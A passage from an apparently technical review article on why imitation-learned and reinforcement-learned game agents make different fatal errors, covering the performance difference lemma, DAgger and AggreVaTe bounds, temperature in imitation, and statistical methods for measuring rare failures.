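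The three-point threshold creates a similar problem. It counts a four-point loss as an error even when the player was 20 points ahead and still wins easily. It does not count a one-point loss, which is fatal for a player who was only half a point ahead, as White was in Husna and Müller's endgame puzzles. Checking whether the estimated winner changes would be closer to the definition of a fatal error, although it would rely heavily on the engine's estimate in close games.

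KataGo's judgment is fallible, as Husna and Müller's exact tests showed. Cerioli and colleagues also acknowledge that using KataGo as the reference may favour programs of similar design, since a program that shares KataGo's weaknesses will tend to make mistakes that KataGo doesn't detect.

### The limits of match results

Whole-game results avoid these problems with references, but they depend on the opponents. Miłosz and colleagues cite a chess agent that uses almost no search and was rated 2895 against people on Lichess but 2299 in a tournament against engines. Part of the difference comes from the two rating scales, since online ratings tend to be high. Still, neither rating describes the agent's strength unless the report also states whom it played.

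Results from even a single tournament can conflict. The version trained with fixed randomness and no pressure for variety was rated half a point below the original network based on games against all opponents, but it won their direct match with 380 wins, 325 losses and 295 draws. Whether it improved depends on whether the goal was to beat the original or to do well against the whole group.

Melee shows more clearly how measured strength depends on the choice of opponents. After the comparison in the table, Janati and colleagues trained both networks further by reinforcement learning. The 75M network then played two opponents that specialize in the character Fox, with both sides playing Fox. It won all 12 games against one and only 2 of 12 against the other. A test suite with more opponents like the first would have made it look much stronger. Most opponents in these tests also had a built-in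 reaction delay of about a third of a second, while the networks had none, and how much this advantage affected the results is unknown.

Even a perfect record against a whole suite of opponents can hide weaknesses like those that the programs trained to exploit KataGo found.

Playing strength also takes many games to measure. In chess, the version with the forward penalty and fixed randomness scored 0.52 per game against the original over 1,000 games, a lead of about 14 Elo points. Given the numbers of wins, draws and losses, the standard error is about 0.013 per game, or 9 Elo points, so even this long match leaves some doubt about which network is better. The 100,000 puzzles can detect a difference of a few tenths of a percentage point. Miłosz and colleagues used them to tune their agent because of this precision, although their own control shows that puzzle results can be misleading about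 strength.

A final score also doesn't show where an agent went wrong, but dividing the games by which player lost the first life gives some idea. Before further training, the 10M Melee network won 7.3% of the games in which it lost the first life, and after it, 41.3%. Its win rate after taking the first life also rose, to 81.7%, so the network didn't improve only by getting ahead more often. The comparison is rough because it covers different games, and a better player may lose the first life in less damaging circumstances.

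Grading individual moves can show more precisely what changed. Miłosz and colleagues examined the 6,840 puzzle positions where the original chess network chose a wrong move. The version trained by reinforcement learning with the forward penalty and adaptive randomness corrected 1,595 of them. It corrected about 41% of those where the original had given the right move a probability above 30%, but none of the 390 where that probability was below 5%. It also failed 383 puzzles that the original had solved, a loss that its higher rating and overall accuracy would not reveal.

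## Why imitation and reinforcement learning leave different errors

The chess network lost about 260 Elo points after puzzle training, even though it had become better at finding winning moves. Accuracy on a chosen set of positions therefore doesn't explain why one training method produces stronger players than another. The earlier experiments leave two main explanations. An agent trained by reinforcement learning may err less often in critical positions, or it may reach fewer of them. The performance difference lemma, a result from reinforcement learning theory, shows how these explanations are related and why a count of fatal errors can't distinguish between them.

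### The cost of one move

Suppose an agent starts from a won position in a game without draws, and its opponent plays perfectly. Let g₀ be the agent's guaranteed result at the start (1 for a win, 0 for a loss), g₁ its guaranteed result after its first move, and so on. After the last move, the guaranteed result is simply the actual result, so

result = g₀ + (g₁ − g₀) + (g₂ − g₁) + …, with one bracket for each of the agent's moves.

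A perfect opponent never changes the guaranteed result. Each bracket is therefore −1 if the agent made a fatal error on that turn and 0 if it didn't. Since g₀ is 1, averaging over many games gives

chance of winning = 1 − Σ P(fatal error on turn t), summed over the agent's turns.

Sun (2021), in *Note on Performance Difference Lemma*, credits the general version to Kakade and Langford (2002), in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning*. For any two policies π and π′ in a game of fixed length,

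V(π) − V(π′) = Σ E[A′(sₜ, aₜ)], summed over the turns t.

V(π) is the average reward that π earns from the start. A′(s, a) is the advantage of move a in position s, or how much π′ would gain or lose by making that move once and then playing normally. E averages over the positions and moves in π's own games. If π is the agent and π′ is a perfect player, the advantage is −1 for a fatal error and 0 for every other move in a won position, which gives the formula above.

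Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) use the same identity in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* and prove it with a series of hybrid players. The first hybrid makes the agent's first move and then plays perfectly, the second makes the agent's first two moves, and so on until the agent plays the whole game. Each hybrid differs from the previous one by a single move, so the drop in results between them is the loss caused by that move.

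The chance of a fatal error on a given turn is the chance that the position is critical multiplied by the chance of a fatal error in a critical position. The share of won games that an agent loses through fatal errors therefore equals the average number of critical turns it faces per game multiplied by its average rate of fatal errors on those turns. Harmless errors don't affect this share, so an agent could miss the reference move on every turn that isn't critical and lose nothing directly.

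### Two exact ways to assign the blame

Harmless errors can still affect which positions come later. In the K = 3 example from the attacker-defender game, a harmless first error added a second critical turn, so a defender with a 10% error rate on critical turns lost 19% of its games instead of 10%. Under the lemma, all 19 percentage points come from the critical turns, 10 from the first and 9 from the second, because the defender reaches the second in only 90% of games.

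The lemma holds for any two policies, so we can swap their roles. The average is then over the perfect player's games, and the advantage depends on the imperfect defender's own chance of winning. The defender would win 90% of games after the correct first move but wins 81% after its harmless error, so the error lowers its chance of winning by 9 percentage points. The perfect player then meets one critical turn, where the defender's 10% error rate accounts for another 10 points, so the total is again 19.

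Both calculations are exact, but they make different assumptions about who finishes the game after a move. Fatal errors account for every lost game if a perfect player finishes it, but if the defender itself does, a move that leaves the guaranteed result unchanged accounts for almost half of the losses. Raghu and colleagues' mistake counts assume a perfect player, so they are not evidence against the view that the better agent wins by avoiding danger.

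An agent that handles critical positions well has little reason to avoid them. If the defender's error rate on critical turns fell from 10% to 1%, the harmless first move would lose about 1 point instead of 9.

### What the training signals weigh

In supervised imitation, the usual loss for a labelled position is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gives to the reference move. The network computes a score for each move and converts the scores into probabilities. Training on this loss raises the reference move's score in proportion to 1 − p, regardless of whether the alternative loses the game or only wastes a turn.

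Policy gradient methods, a common family of reinforcement learning algorithms, change the weights in the direction that raises the average reward. Kakade and Langford give that direction as

Σ d(s) · ∇π(a; s) · Q(s, a), summed over positions s and moves a.

Here d(s) is how often the agent visits position s, ∇π(a; s) is the change in the weights that makes move a more likely, and Q(s, a) is the average result if the agent makes move a and then continues with its current policy. With two legal moves, the gradient for the better move's score is d(s) · p(1 − p) times the difference between the two Q values, where p is the probability that the agent chooses the better move. If the agent is equally likely to win after either move, the gradient is zero.

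The table shows the push in three positions for a network that gives the reference move a probability of 0.9 and errs on 10% of later critical turns. The last column shows the push when the loss is the probability of a fatal error.

| Effect of the wrong move | Chance of winning after the right and the wrong move | Imitation | Reward, per visit | Fatal errors only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loses the game | 90% and 0% | 0.1 | 0.081 | 0.09 |
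| Keeps the win but adds a critical turn | 90% and 81% | 0.1 | 0.0081 | 0 |
| Keeps the win at no extra risk | 90% and 90% | 0.1 | 0 | 0 |

Imitation learning discourages the errors in all three positions equally. Reinforcement learning discourages the fatal error ten times as strongly as the risky but harmless one, and doesn't discourage the third at all. The risky move is discouraged because Q, the move's expected return, depends on the agent's own later mistakes. A loss that counts only fatal errors would not discourage it.

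These weights matter only if the network can't get every position right. With limited capacity or training time, a network trained on rewards will make most of its errors where they have little effect on the reward, while ordinary imitation doesn't weight errors by that effect.

Rewards correct the network only weakly when it is confidently wrong. If p is 0.01, the factor p(1 − p) is also about 0.01, while the push from imitation is 0.99. This fits the chess result in which reinforcement learning corrected none of the 390 puzzle positions where the original network had given the right move less than a 5% chance. The figures in the table are also averages over many games. After a single loss, training makes every move the agent played less likely, whether good or bad, and it takes many games to separate the good moves from the bad.

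The contrast is less clean for AlphaZero. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, write its loss as

(z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + a penalty on large weights,

where z is the game's result, v is the network's estimate of it, π(a) is the share of search visits that went to move a, and p(a) is the network's probability for that move. The middle term is an imitation loss with the search as the expert, and it counts every position equally. Rewards affect the policy only indirectly, by training the value estimates that guide the search. An AlphaZero policy could therefore keep some of the errors typical of imitation. The Racetrack agents used deep Q-learning, which has a different update again, although it too learns from rewards.

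### Putting a price on each error

Imitation learning can go wrong when all errors count equally, as Ross and Bagnell (2014) show in *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning*. In their example, a learner drives near a cliff while an expert labels the positions it reaches, as in DAgger. If the car goes over the edge, every later label is "straight ahead", which is easy to copy. A learner that only maximizes its agreement with the expert may therefore learn to drive off the cliff.

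Their method, AggreVaTe, adds the cost of each error in four steps:

1. The current learner plays until a randomly chosen turn.
2. It tries one move.
3. The expert takes over and finishes the game.
4. The total cost from that move onward becomes the move's price in the training data.

The next network learns to choose moves with low penalties. In a solved game, the solver can supply the penalties directly, 1 for a fatal error and 0 for any other move, without playing the game to the end. Positions that aren't critical then have no effect on training.

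With enough rounds and data, the learner's expected extra loss in a game of T turns is at most Tε, where ε is the average extra loss per turn of the best available policy on the positions collected in training. If a solver scores the moves, Tε is that policy's average number of fatal errors per game. The training loss therefore measures the same quantity that appears in the performance difference lemma, on positions that the learner reaches.

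Scoring each move as if the expert will play the rest of the game can mislead a weaker learner. Ross and Bagnell give an example in which two roads lead to a goal, a short, narrow one between cliffs and a long, safe one. The expert drives the short road without trouble, so turning onto it scores well. A learner that can't stay on the short road will still choose it and eventually fall, even though it could have driven the long road safely.

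If a solver assigned each move a penalty of 0 or 1, training would no longer favour the shorter winning line, but it wouldn't favour the safer one either, because both preserve the win. To favour the safer line, the penalties have to reflect the learner's own chance of completing the win. An older method, SEARN, does this in principle by having the current learner finish the game instead of the expert, although in practice its users usually substitute the expert. Cost-weighted imitation can therefore address the conditional error without addressing exposure, and which of the two it improves depends on whether the learner or the expert finishes the game.

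### When the learner leaves the expert's path

Even with a correctly weighted loss, a learner gets little information about positions missing from its training set. In *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved a bound on the resulting harm when the training positions come from the expert's own play. If a policy disagrees with the expert on an average share ε of those positions, and the penalty per turn is at most 1, then its total penalty over T turns exceeds the expert's by at most T²ε.

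The chance that the learner leaves the expert's path within T turns is at most Tε. Once it has left, it may be in positions it never saw in training and do badly on every remaining turn, for a total loss of up to T. Multiplying the two gives a bound of T²ε. Ross and colleagues point to examples where the loss grows this fast, so no better bound holds for every problem.

In a board game, by contrast, the whole game is worth at most one point. Leaving the expert's path can then lose at most one point, so the bound becomes Tε. With 40 turns and an error rate of 0.5%, the original bound on extra points lost is 8, and the new one is 0.2, or at most 20 extra losses per 100 games.

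The error rate ε in the bound Tε includes harmless errors, while the performance difference lemma counts only fatal ones. A harmless error can take the learner to a position it wasn't trained on, and the bound assumes the worst case, in which every departure from the expert's play ends in a loss. Real agents' loss rates should fall between the two estimates. In Racetrack, passive imitation erred on 4.35% of the graded decisions for dry races that started at rest from random squares. Over 15 turns, the bound on its losses is 65% of races, and its rate of fatal errors alone would predict 9%, while it actually lost 43%. The comparison is rough because the graded positions may not have come from the expert's routes.

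DAgger changes where the learner's errors count. For a policy with error rate ε in its own games, Ross and colleagues prove a bound of uTε, where u is the most that one error can add to the total cost if the expert plays on from there. When an expert driver can quickly steer back into the lane, u is small and the bound grows only linearly with T. DAgger aims to produce such a policy, under several conditions:

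- The expert must be able to label any position the learner reaches.
- Some available policy must have a low error rate on all the collected positions together.
- Training needs a number of rounds that grows roughly with uT, and the simplest version of the theorem assumes unlimited games in each.
- The loss must be strongly convex (shaped like a single bowl), which is not true of neural network training.

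The guarantee is also for the best policy from any round, which may not be the last one.

When a game is worth a single point, one fatal error in a won position loses that point, so u is 1 and DAgger's bound is also Tε. The well-known improvement from T² to T therefore disappears. DAgger still changes the set of positions on which the learner has a low error rate. Its advantage over passive imitation on dry Racetrack roads must come from this change or from having twice as many labels, not from a better dependence on race length.

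### Long games need not defeat imitation

Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, argue that the standard analysis makes passive imitation look worse than it is. They count disagreements per game instead of per move. A deterministic expert always makes the same move in the same position. If such an expert and the network play from the same start, with the same chance events and replies, their games are identical until they first disagree. The share of games with at least one disagreement is therefore the same whether the expert or the network is playing.

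If the network never disagrees with the expert during a game, it gets the expert's result. When a game is worth one point, the network's average score is therefore below the expert's by at most the share of games that contain a disagreement. Multiplying the error rate per move by the number of moves per game, T, can greatly overstate this share, because it counts a game with ten disagreements ten times.

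Training with the logarithmic loss −log p amounts to fitting the probabilities of whole games. Foster and colleagues use this to show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the loss in value is at most

8R · log(2|Π|/δ) / n,

where R is the most that a game can be worth, |Π| is the number of policies the learner chooses among, and n is the number of recorded expert games. The length of the game does not appear. For a million possible policies, R = 1 and 95% confidence, about 14,000 games are enough to come within one percentage point of the expert, whether each game lasts 20 turns or 200.

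The result depends mainly on the learner being able to represent the expert's policy and using the same weights for every turn. If the learner has a separate policy for each turn, the bound again depends on the length of the game. If no available policy matches the expert and some error ε per move is unavoidable, the loss in performance can again be as high as Tε. The theorem also assumes that conditions stay the same after training, but a new opponent could lead to positions that the recorded games never covered.

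When an expert sometimes chooses at random, the bound has an extra term that depends on how much the value of the expert's choices varies. A solver that picks at random among winning moves always keeps the same guaranteed result, so this variation is zero against a perfect opponent. The extra term matters for human experts because their choices include blunders.

Foster and colleagues tested the theory by training networks to copy expert networks with the same architecture. In a walking simulation and the Atari game Beamrider, with rewards scaled to keep the expert's total the same, longer episodes didn't noticeably increase the loss in reward. But in a task that required closing brackets in the right order, longer sequences made imitation worse. They attribute this to the expert needing to be more complex to handle longer sequences. None of these tasks has an opponent looking for weaknesses.

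The theory doesn't contradict the two experiments in which imitation lost. Raghu and colleagues' training positions came from another agent's training games, so the theorem doesn't apply to that experiment. Some of the Racetrack data sets consisted of the expert's own routes, but they were small relative to the network. At 15 turns per route, 100,000 entries are about 6,700 routes, and the network had about 5,800 adjustable weights. If log |Π| is about as large as the number of weights, the bound is well above 1 and permits any result.

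Foster and colleagues also identify cases where labelling the learner's own positions does help, for reasons unrelated to the length of the game. In one two-turn game, the expert's first move follows a complicated random pattern, but the correct response on the next turn is simple. A passive learner has to copy the pattern, while one that can ask for labels in its own positions can ignore it and learn to recover on the next turn.

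In a related example that bears on cost-weighted imitation, the learner also sees the value of every move. These values let it learn quickly if it collects its own positions, but adding them to a fixed set of expert games doesn't reduce the number of games it needs. The example shows that weighting errors by how much value they lose and training on the learner's own positions can work together when neither is enough alone. Foster and colleagues call the earlier construction somewhat contrived, and this one is similar, so neither shows what happens in ordinary games.

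### Positions that reinforcement learning stops visiting

Training on the agent's own games also has a drawback. The policy gradient weights each position by d(s), so positions the agent seldom visits have little influence on what it learns. Kakade and Langford illustrate this with a two-state task. The agent initially spends 20% of its time in the first state. As it learns to collect rewards in the second, that share falls to about one in ten million. Learning in the first state almost stops, even though the agent needs to improve there to earn more.

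Another of their examples is a chain of 50 states with the goal at one end. Two of the three actions move the agent away from the goal and one moves it closer. An agent that picks actions at random needs about 10^15 steps to reach the goal from the far end, and until it does, it has no reward to learn from. A won position that requires a long series of exact moves could present a similar problem, since an untrained agent would almost never win from it.

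Kakade and Langford propose starting some training games from a more even spread of positions. But a network with limited capacity may then lose some accuracy in the positions that matter for its usual games. This can lower the agent's results because, by the lemma, only errors in positions the agent reaches add to the sum.

Grupen and colleagues measured the effect in an AlphaZero agent they trained on Tic-Tac-Toe, a game small enough to check every legal position. The agent learned to play optimally against a perfect opponent, but its value estimates were wrong in many positions, and the errors were largest in positions it had rarely or never reached during training. Error here is the squared difference between the estimate and the true result, so confidently predicting a loss in a won position gives an error close to 4. The error was above 3 in about 4% of positions.

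In one example, the network's policy chose an immediate win while its value estimate for the same position predicted defeat. The loss function rewards accuracy in each output but doesn't require the two to agree. Search can hide bad estimates by looking ahead to positions that the network evaluates correctly, so optimal play with search doesn't show that the network's own estimates are right for every position.

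As a control, Grupen and colleagues trained another agent from random legal starting positions. Its large value errors almost disappeared, which is good evidence that a lack of visits to those positions had caused them. But its policy and value outputs disagreed even more than before. They note that random starts are impractical in larger games. Their own method adds rotated, mirrored or colour-swapped versions of positions on which the network is inconsistent, and sometimes chooses training moves by the value estimates. With this method, errors above 3 fell to 0.6% of positions.

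In a Connect Four experiment, researchers forced a trained agent to make the move it ranked lowest on every turn and collected the endgame positions it misjudged. In 100,000 games, they found 52,768 different positions with an error above 1. They don't report how many endgame positions they checked, so the count doesn't give an error rate. The agent would not choose the forced moves itself, so an opponent may be unable to steer it into some of the misjudged positions.

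Imitation learners and reinforcement learning agents both play badly in unfamiliar positions, but they are unfamiliar with different ones. A passive imitator lacks practice in positions that the expert avoids, and its own mistakes can take it there in any game. A reinforcement learning agent has practised in the positions its mistakes usually lead to, but lacks practice in those that it and its training opponents rarely reach. Its remaining errors therefore do little harm against familiar opponents but can be serious when a new opponent plays differently. Both the results against ordinary opponents and the programs that learned to exploit KataGo fit this account.

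### An imitator that beats its teachers

Most of these arguments assume a perfect expert, but human players also make fatal errors. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) found in *Transcendence* that a network trained to copy human players can make fewer of these errors than they do. They trained chess networks on Lichess games by players rated up to 1000, 1300 or 1500. The networks received only the written moves and the game's outcome, not the board or the players' ratings.

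The improvement depends on temperature, a setting that controls how the program picks a move from the network's probabilities. At a temperature of 1, it plays each move with the probability the network assigns, and near 0, it almost always plays the most likely move. At a temperature of 0.001, the networks trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of around 1500. The network trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass those players.

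Lowering the temperature removes mistakes that players make individually but keeps those that many of them share, because choosing the most likely move works like a vote in which the most common move wins. Suppose 40% of players find the right move in a position and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. At a temperature of 1, the program finds the right move 40% of the time, as the players do. Near 0, it finds it almost every time. But if 40% find the right move and half make the same tempting blunder, the program near 0 plays the blunder almost every time.

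Zhang and colleagues also prove that, under simplified conditions, a network that reproduces the average of its teachers at a temperature of 1 can't beat the best of them. They suggest that the 1500 network failed because its teachers' choices were less varied, and in positions common in the data, they found less variety at higher ratings. Alternatively, a rating of 1500 may be near the limit for a network of this size that plays without seeing the board, since the two successful networks reached about the same rating despite having teachers of different strength.

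To see where the improvement came from, the researchers took 100 games that the 1000 network played at low temperature against the weakest level of Stockfish they used. For each move, they compared Stockfish's estimate of the winning chance with the average for 100 moves sampled at a temperature of 1. Low temperature raised the estimate by 2.15 percentage points on average and by more than 5 points in some positions. They conclude that the gain comes mainly from large improvements in a few positions, as expected if low temperature removes occasional blunders.

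This measure is based on the performance difference lemma but isn't the quantity in the lemma. Stockfish's estimate assumes strong play after the move, whereas the lemma would require the network's winning chances if it kept playing at a temperature of 1. Adding up 2.15 points per move over an average of 38 moves would give a total gain of 82 points, which is impossible for a network expected to lose more games than it wins against this opponent. The measure can suggest which moves improved, but not how much each contributed to the results.

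Supervised imitation can therefore remove some fatal errors without any reward, provided that the errors come from inconsistent teachers. This can't explain or repair the losses in the attacker-defender game or Racetrack, where the labels came from exact methods and contained no teachers' blunders for a majority vote to remove. The effect also means that a comparison between imitation and reinforcement learning should use the same temperature for both, because otherwise part of the difference may come from how the program picks its moves rather than from what the network has learned.

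### Separating the causes

Existing experiments isolate some of these causes. The gap between DAgger and passive imitation in Racetrack mostly reflects the different positions they trained on, though DAgger also had more labels. Grupen and colleagues used random starts to isolate the effect of visits on value errors, and Zhang and colleagues changed only the temperature. Kong and colleagues added solver labels while their AlphaZero agent still generated its own positions, but they measured accuracy, not playing strength.

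None of these experiments separates the effect of the weight given to an error from the effect of the assumption about who plays the rest of the game. Separating them would take one experiment with six networks, one for each combination of two sources of positions and three ways of weighting errors. The first two rows of the table contain ordinary imitation and the controls already suggested for the attacker-defender game, and the last row adds a test of avoidance.

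| Weight of an error | Fixed set of positions | Positions from the network's own games |
|---|---|---|
| Equal for all errors | Ordinary imitation | DAgger |
| Drop in the guaranteed result | Imitation weighted by a solver | AggreVaTe with a solver |
| Drop in the network's own chance of winning | Imitation weighted by the network's own results | Similar to SEARN |

The attacker-defender game would suit the whole experiment, because an experimenter can estimate the network's own chance of winning after each of the two choices by playing out many games. All six networks should have the same architecture, train on the same number of labelled positions, face the same attacker, and always play their most likely move. A seventh network, trained by reinforcement learning on wins and losses alone, would be the comparison.

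The avoidance explanation predicts that weighting errors by the guaranteed result and training on the network's own games will not close the gap, even when combined. It also predicts that networks whose errors are weighted by their own chance of winning will face fewer critical turns than those weighted by the guaranteed result. If the reinforcement learning agent still wins more often than any of the six networks, the cause lies elsewhere in its training, perhaps in how it explores or in how its positions gradually change as it improves.

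## How to measure fatal errors in a learned agent

In Racetrack, passive imitation had the lowest rate of fatal choices in one test and the most crashes in another. These results are consistent because the tests used different positions. Disagreements over why one agent beats another are therefore partly about measurement. A researcher must first decide which moves are errors, which positions to test the agents in, and which opponents they should play.

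### The reference and the positions

The reference for fatal errors should be the set of all moves that keep the guaranteed result. A researcher who also cares about speed can count slow wins separately. The solver has to apply the same rules as the game. Anderson and colleagues set aside two chess rules that can turn a win into a draw, on repeated positions and on 50 moves without progress, because these hardly affected their data on human players. Setting them aside for Garrido Merchán's queen network would hide every failure, because that network moved aimlessly until it reached the move limit.

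Each agent then plays a set of games, and the solver grades every move. The researcher should report the error rate over all moves, the fatal error rate in critical positions and the exposure. Critical turns per game are a better measure of exposure than the share of turns that are critical, because a cautious agent may play longer games.

Figures from an agent's own games can't show whether it plays critical positions well or just meets easier ones. Researchers also need to test the agents on a shared set, which they can build by pooling critical positions from every agent's games and recording where each came from. In this hypothetical example, each agent chooses a move in both sets of positions.

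| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Critical turns per game | 2 | 5 |
| Fatal error rate in A's critical positions | 4% | 2% |
| Fatal error rate in B's critical positions | 9% | 4% |
| Fatal errors per game, in its own games | 0.08 | 0.20 |

On either set of positions, B makes at most half as many fatal errors as A. The agents look equally skilled when judged on their own games because each errs on 4% of its critical turns. A gets better results only because it meets fewer and easier critical positions.

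Each of the four views needs a different figure.

| View | Figure that tests it |
|---|---|
| Fatal errors explain the gap | Fatal error rate on the shared critical positions |
| Avoiding dangerous positions explains it | Critical turns per game, and how dangerous they are |
| Only correctness in every position counts | Error rate over all positions, or over all those an opponent can force |
| Only whole-game results count | Results against a stated group of opponents |

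The error rate over an agent's own moves doesn't directly test any of them. It is still worth reporting because comparing it with the other figures shows how misleading it would have been on its own.

### Perfect and ordinary opponents

In a game without draws, an agent that starts from a won position against a perfect opponent makes exactly one fatal error in each game it loses, so counting its losses counts its fatal errors. For the KataGo match described earlier, Haque, Husna and colleagues report in *Evaluating Strong Engines Against Perfect Endgame Play* that KataGo won 109 of 120 such Go endgames against the exact solver. The solver won all 120 when it took KataGo's side. KataGo's 11 losses give a 95% interval for the loss rate of about 5% to 16%. The true uncertainty is larger, because the positions came from games on only nine puzzles and so resemble one another.

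An opponent that plays perfectly isn't necessarily hard to play against. In a lost position every move loses, so a solver that looks only at the guaranteed result chooses among moves without regard to how hard they are to answer. A tougher solver would choose the move that leaves the agent with the most ways to go wrong. Anderson and colleagues ask whether strong human players also steer opponents toward such positions, but leave the question open.

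Long matches against ordinary opponents are also needed. *Unsound Search with Policy and Value Networks in Legends of Code and Magic*, a 2026 paper on a card game, gives a win rate's margin of error after 1,000 games as 3 percentage points either way. Reducing the margin to 1 point takes about 9,600 games. The paper therefore fixed the number of games in advance, which also prevents a researcher from stopping while the favoured agent happens to be ahead.

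Self-play can reveal fatal errors, and give a minimum for the share of games that contain them, even when there is no solver. Perfect players always get the same result from the same starting position, so, as Haque and colleagues point out, a program that sometimes wins as each colour when playing itself must be making mistakes. If the first player wins 60% of the games and loses 40%, for example, at least 40% of the games contain a fatal error, whichever side should have won.

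### Adjusting for difficulty

A fair comparison also has to account for each position's blunder potential, β, which is the share of legal moves that are blunders. Anderson and colleagues studied 24.6 million positions from fast online games between amateurs and 880,000 from international tournaments.

A simple model fits both groups fairly well. Suppose a player is c times as likely to choose any given safe move as any given blunder. The blunder rate is then

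r = β / (c(1 − β) + β).

The best fit was c ≈ 15 for the online players and c ≈ 100 for the tournament players. The model gives these rates:

| Blunder potential | Online players | Tournament players |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| 0.5 | 6.3% | 1.0% |
| 0.9 | 37.5% | 8.3% |

Solving the formula for c turns a blunder rate into a measure of skill that takes danger into account:

c = [β/(1 − β)] ÷ [r/(1 − r)].

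An agent that errs 2% of the time at a potential of 0.5 has c = 49. One that errs 4% of the time at a potential of 0.8 has c = 96, so it is more skilful despite having twice the error rate.

Danger mattered more than skill in the human data. Among online players rated between 1200 and 1800, an increase of 0.2 in blunder potential raised the blunder rate by more than a 600-point drop in rating did. Anderson and colleagues also trained a program to predict whether a player had blundered, using equal numbers of blunders and safe moves so that guessing would be right half the time. The program was right 55% of the time when given only the players' ratings and 73% when given only the blunder potential. Further details of the position raised this to 75%, and adding the ratings didn't improve it. Yet a player rated 1800 almost always beats one rated 1200, so a difference in skill can decide games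 even when it is hard to detect in single moves.

Some blunders are more tempting than others, which the model doesn't account for. In a few common positions, stronger players blundered more often than weaker ones. When only one move was safe, players blundered more often if the opponent would have trouble punishing the mistake, presumably because such a blunder is harder to recognize. When Anderson and colleagues compared players in the same position, ratings predicted blunders better, with 62% accuracy.

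Reporting an agent's fatal error rate separately for several ranges of blunder potential is therefore safer than relying on a single value of c. Researchers can also group positions by decision depth, which for a winning move is the distance to checkmate. In the chess tests by Haque and colleagues, even a small search removed every error at depths below 35. Neither measure is sure to capture which positions are difficult for a network, since KataGo loses from some Go positions that are easy for human players.

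### The cost of a random move

Computing blunder potential requires a solver. In *Blunder Cost in Go and Hex* (2012), Brausen, Hayward and colleagues instead used an experiment to estimate how much a move matters. They had a program play against a copy of itself that made one random move at a fixed point in the game and otherwise played normally. The blunder cost at that point is the drop in the copy's win rate.

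The Go program Fuego won 47% of its games as Black on a 9-by-9 board. When its first move was random, it won 33%, a drop of 14 percentage points. A random 11th move lowered the win rate by 29 points. On a 13-by-13 board, a random first move lowered it by less than 4 points, and the drop reached about 25 points only around move 50. Each win rate comes from up to 500 games and has a margin of error of about 4 points, so the margin for a drop is about 6 points. A random first move on the larger board may therefore have no effect on the win rate.

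If both sides play perfectly after a random move from a won position, the cost equals the blunder potential, β, because the mover's chance of winning falls from 100% to 1 − β. Brausen and colleagues checked this in Hex, a game in which players try to connect opposite sides of the board. On a seven-by-seven board, 27 of the 49 opening moves (55%) win, and their program, MoHex, won 57% of its games after a random opening. From the 12th move on, its win rates after a blunder almost exactly matched the share of moves that a solver found to be winning.

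But the random opening had a blunder cost of only 22 points, while its blunder potential was 45%. MoHex won just 79% of its normal games as the first player, although a perfect player would win them all. These losses in normal play made the random move look less harmful. Blunder cost therefore reflects the program's strength as well as the danger of the position, and the two are hard to separate. Brausen and colleagues expected a stronger program to lose more from a random move, but on a nine-by-nine Hex board, a version with four times as much search seemed to lose less, and they couldn't explain why.

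A random move is also a poor imitation of a strong agent's mistakes, which usually look reasonable. The method is better at showing which parts of a game are dangerous than at predicting how an agent will fail there.

### When a test finds no errors

A strong agent may make so few fatal errors that an ordinary test finds none. In the ending of queen against rook, the strong Leela network with search made 46 fatal errors in 1,579,833 positions, or about one in 34,000. The chance that a random sample of 10,000 positions contains none of them is

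(1 − 46/1,579,833)^10,000 ≈ 0.75.

Three out of four researchers who ran this test would see a perfect score.

A perfect score puts an upper limit on the error rate. If the true rate is r and the positions are independent, the probability of no errors in n positions is (1 − r)^n. This falls to 5% when r is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 20 is close to 3. So after n positions without an error, a researcher can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 3/n. For 10,000 positions, the limit is about 0.03%, roughly ten times Leela's actual rate.

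A random sample would need about 103,000 positions to have a 95% chance of including even one of Leela's errors. Estimating the error rate to within 20% requires about 100 errors, and so more than three million random positions. That is twice as many as the ending contains, so it is easier to test them all.

Comparing two good agents also takes a large sample. Suppose one agent makes one fatal error per 10,000 critical positions and the other makes one per 20,000. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, a researcher would need about 470,000 positions for each agent if each were tested on a separate sample. Testing both agents on the same positions can reduce this number, because positions that both get wrong don't affect the comparison. If the weaker agent also made every error that the better agent made, about 160,000 positions would be enough.

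Moves from the same game are not independent. An agent that plays 250 games of 40 moves without a fatal error has made 10,000 non-fatal moves, but many of them came in similar positions. It is safer to count games and conclude, with about 95% confidence, that fewer than 1.2% (3/250) contain a fatal error.

### Searching for failures

Random testing is poorly suited to finding rare, catastrophic failures. In *Rigorous Agent Evaluation*, Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2018) trained an agent to keep a simulated human body standing, using up to 300,000 training episodes. The trained agent fell in about one episode in 110,000. Another 300,000 random tests would have about a 6.5% chance of finding no falls, so a researcher could run as many test episodes as training episodes and wrongly conclude that the agent never falls.

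Their alternative uses the agent's own history. Earlier versions of the agent fail more often, so a second network can learn from them which starting conditions are dangerous. The search then repeats two steps until it finds a failure:

1. Draw many starting conditions at random and pick the one that the second network rates as most dangerous.
2. Run the trained agent from there.

Uesato and colleagues tried this on five agents in each of two simulations. The median number of episodes needed to find a failure was 33 in the standing task, compared with 110,000 for random testing, and 5 in a driving simulator, compared with 1,000. Repeating the starts that had caused failures in training was often an easy improvement on random testing, but it found no failures for one of the standing agents. That agent had learned to handle those starts and could still fall from others.

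A search that looks for failures finds them much more often than they occur in normal use, so the count needs a correction. Suppose the starts rated as risky make up 1% of starts in normal use but half of 1,000 tests. Each risky start is 50 times as common in the tests as in normal use, so a failure there counts as 1/50 of a failure. If 25 of the 500 risky starts fail and none of the others do, the estimated failure rate is 25 × (1/50) ÷ 1,000, or 0.05%.

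With this kind of correction, Uesato and colleagues estimated the standing agent's failure rate to within a factor of three, with 95% confidence, from 15,000 episodes, compared with 510,000 for random testing. They also used the method to choose among 50 versions of the agent. In random testing, 36 versions never failed and so tied for best. Using guided tests, the researchers selected a version more than three times as reliable as one picked at random from those 36.

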